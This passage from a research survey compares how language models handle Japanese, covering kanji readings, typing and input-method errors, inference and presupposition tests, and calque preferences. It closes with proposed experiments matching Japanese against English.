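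Further training on Japanese helped a great deal, as these error rates in parse mode show.

| Starting model | Original (%) | Swallow version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.58 | 2.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.07 | 9.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.33 | 5.74 |

The Swallow versions made 44% to 57% fewer errors than the models they started from. This is good evidence that Japanese text teaches models readings that they can hardly learn from English. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the error rate also fell with model size, from 42% at 2B to 6% at 27B. Very small models sometimes replaced the words altogether, as when Gemma 3 4B turned *hito to deau* ("to meet people") into *tojin to dooga*.

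The lowest error rates were 0.52% for Claude Opus 4.6 in parse mode and 0.53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in direct mode, or about one wrong kana in 190. OpenJTalk, the best conventional dictionary-based program, had an error rate of 1.03%. Language models and dictionary-based programs fail on different words. OpenJTalk misread words missing from its dictionary, such as 甘味料 (*kanmiryō*, "sweetener"), while Claude misread the common word 本名 (*honmyō*, "real name") as *honme*.

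Hu, Zhan and Lin (2026), in *Dictionary-Constrained Grapheme-to-Phoneme for Unsegmented Languages from LLM-Annotated Data*, tested more recent models on 13,536 sentences that cover the official readings of all 2,136 kanji. GPT-5.6 Sol read 99.85% of the target words correctly (about 20 errors), and Gemini 3.1 Pro read 99.78%. Two widely used dictionary programs, MeCab and Sudachi, scored 96.7% and 97.3%. The leading models therefore make very few errors when reading everyday kanji in context. However, the test sentences make the intended reading clear, and names of people and places often have readings that are not on the official list. Koriyama calls such names a major source of errors in speech synthesis and leaves a proper test of them to future work.

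Systems that turn text directly into speech are much less reliable. *Sarashina2.2-TTS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems on each official kanji reading, 15 times across three sentences. The systems almost always read 出 correctly in the common word 出発 (*shuppatsu*, "departure"), where its reading *shutsu* changes slightly to *shup*. But four of the five misread it at least 14 times out of 15 in 出納 (*suitō*, "receipts and payments"), where it has the rare reading *sui*.

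The fifth system, Sarashina, failed 12 times at first. After Liu and colleagues trained it on artificial speech that covered every official reading, it no longer made this mistake. Overall, the share of readings it got right all 15 times rose only slightly, from 79.8% to 81.5%. The other systems ranged from 58% to 80%. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes by the speech recogniser that scored the recordings.

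### How typing by sound creates new errors

To write 参加 (*sanka*, "participation"), a user usually types the letters s-a-n-k-a. Software called an input method converts them into kana and then suggests kanji with that reading. The user accepts the suggestion or picks another.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated four typing errors: hitting a neighbouring key, adding a letter, leaving one out, and swapping two. Such an error usually leaves most of an English word intact, but in Japanese it happens before the text is converted to kanji, so one wrong letter can change several characters. The input method also adds errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested five types of error.

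| Error | Intended text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | *sanka* → 参加 ("participation") | *sanak* → 三亜k (nonsense) |
| Wrong letter | *noseru* → 乗せる ("place on") | *nosetu* → の節 (unrelated words) |
| Wrong word with the same sound | *sanka* → 参加 ("participation") | *sanka* → 酸化 ("oxidation") |
| Japanese input left on | minecraft | みねcらft |
| Wide letters | AI | ＡＩ |

The wide letters in the last row look almost the same as ordinary ones, but a computer stores them as different characters, so a tokenizer may split them differently.

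Choosing the wrong homophone can change what a user is asking for. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) gives the example of a request for flights before 2:30 on a Tuesday afternoon. The user meant to write 以前 (*izen*, "before") but selected 依然 (*izen*, "still"). A spelling checker would accept either word by itself, but a reader who knows that they sound alike can easily guess which one was intended.

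### What the errors cost

Mibayashi and Ohshima took 128 multiple-choice questions from each of three Japanese tests, which cover exam subjects, everyday knowledge and knowledge of Japan. A program introduced errors into about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, but not into the answer options or worked examples. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

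| Error | Accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | |
| Two letters swapped | 56.2 | −4.7 |
| Wrong letter | 54.2 | −6.7 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5 | −0.4 |
| Japanese input left on | 60.9 | 0.0 |
| Wide letters | 61.0 | +0.1 |

Swapped and wrong letters did most of their damage on everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points. It fell by only 1 to 4 points on the other two tests. The everyday questions are generally short, so a single garbled word may remove much of the information. The models also found them easier to begin with, which left more room for a fall. (These figures come from the models' individual scores, because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match them.)

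The other three errors seem almost harmless, but the test may not have challenged the models enough. The program could replace a word with a homophone only if the word was on a prepared list, and it could imitate a forgotten input switch only in questions that contained Latin letters. Mibayashi and Ohshima write that every question received at least one error, but it is hard to see how a question without any suitable word could have. They do not report how many questions changed.

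Even when a question has been changed, the answer may not depend on the changed word. In one example, the program replaced 現在 (*genzai*, "currently") with 原罪 (*genzai*, "original sin") in a question about Nintendo controllers, and the model still answered correctly. The model may have recognised the sound, or it may have ignored the word and relied on the rest of the question. A better test would use sentences like the flight request, where the answer depends on the word, and compare a replacement that sounds the same with one that does not. If models coped better with the same-sounding word, that would be evidence that they use their knowledge of readings.

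#### Did size or Japanese training help?

The results for related models show no simple pattern. The last two columns give the loss in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without errors (%) | Loss from swapped letters | Loss from wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina 0.5B | 35.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Sarashina 1B | 43.8 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Sarashina 3B | 69.8 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| LLM-jp-3 7.2B | 57.8 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
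| LLM-jp-3 13B | 61.5 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.8 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss Swallow, trained on examples | 78.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss Swallow, with reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 6.2 | 9.6 |

The smallest Sarashina model lost the least, but its score had little room to fall because it was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger LLM-jp model lost somewhat less than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues tested languages that people type letter by letter and found a clearer benefit of size in Google's Gemma 3 models. With errors in 10% of the words, the smallest model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed no such trend.

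The evidence on Japanese training is also mixed. One Swallow version of gpt-oss-20b lost fewer points than the original, while the other lost about as many. With 384 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. Mibayashi and Ohshima cut off the output of these three reasoning models at 1,024 tokens, so some of the wrong answers may be unfinished. That could explain why the version with reinforcement learning scored almost 4 points higher with wide letters than with normal text.

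The models in the study also use different tokenizers, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the tokenizer's effect, and Mibayashi and Ohshima leave that question to future work. They did not test any leading commercial models. Models that read kanji almost perfectly should be better at recovering the intended word from a homophone, though for a string like 三亜k they would also have to work out which keys the user pressed.

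## Would the same failures appear in English?

Some errors, such as picking the wrong kanji when typing, can occur only in languages like Japanese. But English has words for "also", "or" and "than" too, and a model that misjudges them in Japanese may misjudge them in English. GPT-5.2 got only 42% of FoNLI's presupposition problems right, but without an English version of the same problems, we can't tell whether Japanese was the cause.

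A low score like this has three main explanations, which predict different results. The model may be weak at this kind of inference in any language, it may carry English meanings or constructions into Japanese, or it may have been trained on too little Japanese.

| Explanation | Patterns both languages have | Patterns only Japanese has | Wrong answers in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at the inference | equally bad in both languages | about as bad as similar shared patterns | the same as in English |
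| English carried over | about equally good in both languages | bad where English suggests another answer | often right for the English translation |
| Too little Japanese | worse in Japanese | worst with rare words and forms | no special resemblance to English |

More than one explanation can be true, and a model that is weak in Japanese is more likely to fall back on English. More Japanese text should help under either of the last two explanations, so Swallow's lead over Llama on comparatives doesn't distinguish between them.

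### Word-overlap traps

Researchers described the lexical overlap heuristic in English before they looked for it in Japanese. The standard English test is HANS, from 2019. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) quotes a HANS example in which the premise, "The judge and the president advised the scientist", does not entail the hypothesis, "The scientist advised the judge". According to *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), HANS targets three shortcuts. A model may answer *yes* because the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, because it contains them as an unbroken string, or because the hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause within it.

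*UNMASK* (2026) reports results for BERT-base, an English model of the same generation as those tested on JaNLI. After ordinary training, it scored 84.6% on a standard English inference set but only 52.4% on HANS. On the examples where every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow, it scored 9.5%. The Japanese models' scores of about 50% on JaNLI were therefore not unusual for small models of that period.

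Some JaNLI patterns also occur in English. "The student or the child is playing" does not imply "The student is playing" in either language. Yanaka and Mineshima found that Japanese BERT trained on JSICK scored 50.2% on such problems with "or", 50.1% on those with changed word order or swapped particles, and 63.2% on those with negation. After training on 700 JaNLI problems, it scored 99.0% on "or" and 98.6% on negation, but only 79.2% on word order and particles. The shortcut initially hid any difference between the shared and Japanese patterns, but word order and particles proved harder to learn.

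There is less evidence about the shortcut in large models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that these models tend to do better on inferences about metaphors when the premise and hypothesis share more wording. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may be easier.

### Presuppositions in English

*Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) describes IMPPRES (2020) as the first inference dataset designed to test presuppositions and other unstated meanings. BERT recognised some English presuppositions, but models often failed to generalise beyond particular trigger words. IMPPRES avoided complicated conditionals by using the fixed frame "If ..., that's OK".

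CONFER adds the harder cases, with 18,000 pairs built around "again" and possessives such as "his sister". "If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up at the airport" presupposes that John has a sister, but "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" doesn't presuppose that Guy has a daughter. Azin and colleagues also negate the sentences, turn them into questions and put them after "Sam believes that". They conclude that the models they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, struggle with these inferences. That fits a general weakness rather than one specific to Japanese, but most of FoNLI's presupposition problems are simpler than CONFER's.

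A newer study suggests that GPT-5 does detect presuppositions in English. For *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 120 people and four models rated, from 0 to 7, how likely the presuppositions of 90 sentences were. GPT-5 rated "she has a wetsuit" a 6 after reading "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Its average ratings ranged from 5.4 to 6.5 across conditions, while people averaged about 5.3 even on the sentences they rated highest.

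GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with people's, and Azin and colleagues think it relied on the word "her". More relevant to the comparison with Japanese, GPT-5 generally accepted what the possessive presupposes, whereas GPT-5.2 usually missed what *mo* ("also") presupposes. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the studies used different trigger words and model versions, and the rating scale had no *unknown* option.

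Models can also be too willing to accept what a question presupposes. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures factual accuracy as questions presuppose a claim more and more strongly. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort fell from 71% at the weakest of five levels to 55% at the strongest, while that of Qwen3 32B with reasoning fell only from 72% to 69%. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b probably fell because it accepts false claims, which is roughly the opposite of answering *unknown* to a presupposition.

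The closest English evidence on focus words is in Pasternak (2026), *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. Its test has 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed, as marked by capitals, italics or similar means. For example, after "The doctor greeted the nurse", a speaker can add "and the PATIENT greeted the nurse, too", but not "and the patient greeted the NURSE, too". "Only" accounts for 52 of the pairs and "too" for 50.

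All 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, gave the appropriate sentence the higher probability more often than chance. This result combines six kinds of focus, so it doesn't show how well the models handle "too" by itself. Choosing where to put the stress is also a different task from concluding that someone else came. Mikami and Yanaka mention English inference sets that include words like "only" and "even", but none designed to test those words.

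Pasternak also compared ways of scoring the same knowledge. Small models did better when scored by the probability they gave each sentence than when asked which sentence was better. Some of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked. Comparing an English probability score with a Japanese question-and-answer score could therefore suggest a language gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

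### The same syllogisms in both languages

The NeuBAROCO dataset allows a direct comparison between Japanese and English. It consists of syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. For example, "All humans are mammals" and "No mammal is a crocodile" imply "No crocodile is human". In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged 790 of these problems in each language without being shown solved examples. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

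| Correct answer | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Japanese | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *yes* | 84.3 | 82.3 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| *no* | 42.0 | 51.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 |
| *unknown* | 28.7 | 3.2 | 50.3 | 44.3 |
| All problems | 49.8 | 40.0 | 71.8 | 70.4 |

GPT-4's totals in the two languages differ by only 11 problems, and in both it had far more trouble with *unknown* than with the other labels. This is good evidence of a general weakness. GPT-3.5 solved 77 fewer problems in Japanese. It solved 89 fewer of the *unknown* problems but more of the contradictions. In Japanese it seems to have answered *yes* or *no* almost whenever the premises didn't determine the answer.

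Ozeki and colleagues also had the models translate 90 of the problems into logical formulas. GPT-4 translated 87 correctly from English and 86 from Japanese. GPT-3.5 had more trouble interpreting the Japanese sentences, translating 82 problems correctly from English but only 64 from Japanese. It made the same negation error in both languages, confusing "some are not" with "none are". For example, it took an English sentence about one police officer who is not a public servant to mean that no police officer is a public servant.

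On a separate set of 80 multiple-choice problems, GPT-4 did better in Japanese (95%) than in English (84%). Llama 2 70B also did better in Japanese, by 10 points, while its Swallow version did 10 points better in English. Ten points is only eight problems, so these differences may be due to chance. People averaged 53% in Japanese, but there is no English score to compare this with, so we don't know whether the translation made the problems easier. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023), which introduced an earlier version, notes that the problems were originally in Japanese and that the translators standardised words like "all" and "some" in the English.

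These models are now obsolete, and syllogisms test little that is specific to Japanese, though the wording does differ from English. For example, "No mammal is a crocodile" becomes *Dono honyūrui-mo wani-de nai* (which mammal-*mo* crocodile-is NOT), with a negative ending that the English sentence lacks.

### Do models prefer Japanese copied from English?

CALQUE tests the second explanation. A calque is an overly literal translation, such as "I play of the cello" for the French *Je joue du violoncelle*. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, took 669 meanings involving body parts, everyday activities and the senses. They expressed each one naturally in English and in up to six other languages, then copied each language's construction into the other. Here is one set of four sentences:

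| | Natural | Copied from the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English | I have a fly in my eye. | A fly is entering eye. |
| Japanese | *Hae-ga me-ni haitte-iru.* (fly-SUBJECT eye-in is.entering) | *Watashi-wa watashi-no me-no naka-ni hae-o motte-iru.* (I-TOPIC my eye's inside-in fly-OBJECT am.holding) |

GPT-5.1 drafted many of the sentences, and native speakers corrected them and marked how strongly they preferred the natural version. Nakai and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference, which left 1,660 pairs in English and 519 comparing natural Japanese with Japanese copied from English. They scored 39 models with SLOR, the measure used for JBLiMP. A model fails a pair if it scores the copied sentence higher, so guessing would fail 50% of pairs. The table shows failure rates for five models.

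| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.1 | 45.9 | 36.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 6.0 | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Swallow 13B | 6.2 | 37.8 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Llama 2 13B | 4.4 | 63.6 | 41.2 |

Swallow 13B and Chinese Llama 2 both started from the same Llama 2 model and were trained further in Japanese and Chinese respectively. Each does far better than the other in its own language, and they are within 5 points of each other in English, German, Swedish, French and Portuguese. Further training in a language evidently helps a model learn that language's constructions. But Swallow still preferred the copied sentence more than a third of the time, and LLM-jp-3 172B, trained from scratch with much more Japanese, did slightly worse.

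#### Is English the cause?

A model could fail these pairs because it doesn't know Japanese well enough to recognise any unnatural sentence. Nakai and colleagues therefore also wrote Japanese sentences modelled on German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. They compared only cases where the native annotator strongly preferred the natural Japanese to both the English-style sentence and the one modelled on the other language. On average, models favoured the natural Japanese by a smaller margin over the English-style sentences than over the others. Poor knowledge of Japanese alone would not explain this difference, so it is the best evidence for English influence.

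The sentences copied from other languages may still have been more obviously wrong, because "strongly prefer" covers a wide range. In 15 of a sample of 50 control pairs, a second annotator did not prefer the natural sentence. The models may also have learned some English-style Japanese from Japanese text translated from English by people or machines. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge they could not separate this from direct interference between the languages.

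The difference between 5% and 46% failures probably exaggerates the language gap. Native speakers strongly preferred the natural sentence in 86% of the English pairs but in only 56% of the Japanese ones. "I play of the cello" is plainly wrong, whereas many of the English-style Japanese sentences are merely clumsy. When Nakai and colleagues used only the pairs with strong preferences, models still favoured the natural sentences more clearly in English, so the unequal share of strong preferences doesn't explain the whole difference.

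#### Does the result depend on the score?

Nakai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log probability per token, which, unlike SLOR, does not correct for word frequency. Models still did better in English and still had trouble rejecting English-style Japanese, so the frequency correction does not explain the main result.

However, both measures are averages over tokens, as perplexity is, so they can favour a longer sentence even when the model gives it a lower total probability. All 28 English-centred models gave a better score to *Watashi-wa watashi-no senaka-o kai-ta* ("I scratched my back", with both pronouns) than to the natural *Senaka-o kai-ta*. The natural sentence is much shorter, so length may explain part of this result. Total probability has the opposite bias, towards short sentences, so a fair test would need pairs of equal length or a preceding sentence that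 makes the subject clear.

Some pairs also differ in more than the construction being tested. All 28 models chose *Chesu-o asobi-mashi-ta* over the natural *Chesu-o shi-ta* ("played chess"). The first version copies English by using the verb for playing games, but it also has the polite ending *-mashi-ta*, while the natural version is plain. The polite ending may explain the models' choice.

Gemma 4 31B failed 5% of the English pairs before instruction training and 29% after it. The training is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at English, so the probabilities that chat models give to isolated sentences may be a poor measure of their language ability.

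### Which Japanese tests have an English counterpart?

Most of the Japanese tests discussed so far do not have a matched English version.

| Test | Matched English condition? |
|---|---|
| NeuBAROCO (syllogisms) | yes, but with human scores only in Japanese |
| CALQUE (constructions) | yes, but with stronger human preferences in English |
| JSICK (translated sentence pairs) | yes, but with newly checked labels only in Japanese |
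| JaNLI (overlap traps) | no, although its design follows HANS |
| Comparatives | no |
| FoNLI (focus particles) | no |
| JBLiMP and JCoLA (acceptability) | no |

The translated mathematics tests have English versions, but they provide little evidence about how models handle particles or presuppositions. HANS and JaNLI can't serve as a matched pair of tests because their sentences, training data and models differ.

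Mikami and colleagues suspected that English influenced the errors on "heavier than Jiro or Saburo", but this is hard to confirm without an English condition. Treating *izyoo-ni* as plain "than" could also come from English, or from the word being too rare in the training data.

### A comparison that could decide

A better experiment would combine four kinds of problem, for example:

| Kind of pattern | Example | Correct answer |
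|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both languages | "Taro also came." Did someone else come? | *yes* in both |
| Different answers | "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo." Is he heavier than Jiro? | *yes* in English on the "both" reading, *unknown* in Japanese |
| Only in Japanese | *Taro-shika ko-nakatta.* Did Taro come? | *yes* |
| Only in English | "Someone is cutting mushrooms." More than one? | *yes*; the Japanese noun leaves it open |

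Native speakers of each language would need to solve the same problems, since they may disagree about what a sentence implies. For patterns that both languages have, the extra cost of Japanese is then

(human score − model score in Japanese) − (human score − model score in English).

If people score 95% in both languages and a model scores 45% in Japanese and 50% in English, the model trails people by 50 points in Japanese and 45 in English. The gap is only 5 points larger in Japanese, so most of the Japanese gap would reflect a general weakness.

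Problems whose answers differ between Japanese and English would test whether models apply English patterns to Japanese. If a model failed on the Japanese "or" comparison but handled "or" correctly in other Japanese sentences, English would be the likely cause, especially if a model trained mainly on Japanese made the error less often. If a model instead made errors in Japanese but not in English on patterns the two languages share, and did worst with rare words, the more likely cause would be too little Japanese training data.

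Researchers should write half the shared problems in Japanese first and half in English first, so that neither language is always the translated one. They should also use the same prompts, label orders and scoring method in both languages. Testing both Llama and Swallow would show which errors further Japanese training removes.

#### When English has no equivalent

For some constructions, researchers can match either the meaning or the form of the Japanese in English, but not both. "Only Taro came" has the meaning of the *shika* sentence without its negative verb. "Nobody but Taro came" has a negative word, but in a different place and in a less common phrase. Testing both sentences would help show whether the negation misleads the model. Like *izyoo-ni*, "even heavier than" implies that the other person is heavy, but "even" signals this more openly.

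Omitted subjects and honorific verbs are even harder to compare with English. An English pronoun such as "she" can test whether a model works out who someone is, but unlike an omitted subject, the pronoun shows that there is someone to identify. English has polite requests but no regular verb forms for respect or humility. For these features, it is better to compare models with native speakers of Japanese, and to compare Japanese with languages that share part of the system, such as Korean.

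Researchers could also explain in the prompt that *shika* with a negative verb means "only", then test the model on new sentences. If accuracy rose sharply, the model could already draw the inference and had mainly lacked the Japanese rule or failed to apply it. If accuracy barely changed, and the model also failed on "Nobody but Taro came", the difficulty would probably not be specific to Japanese.
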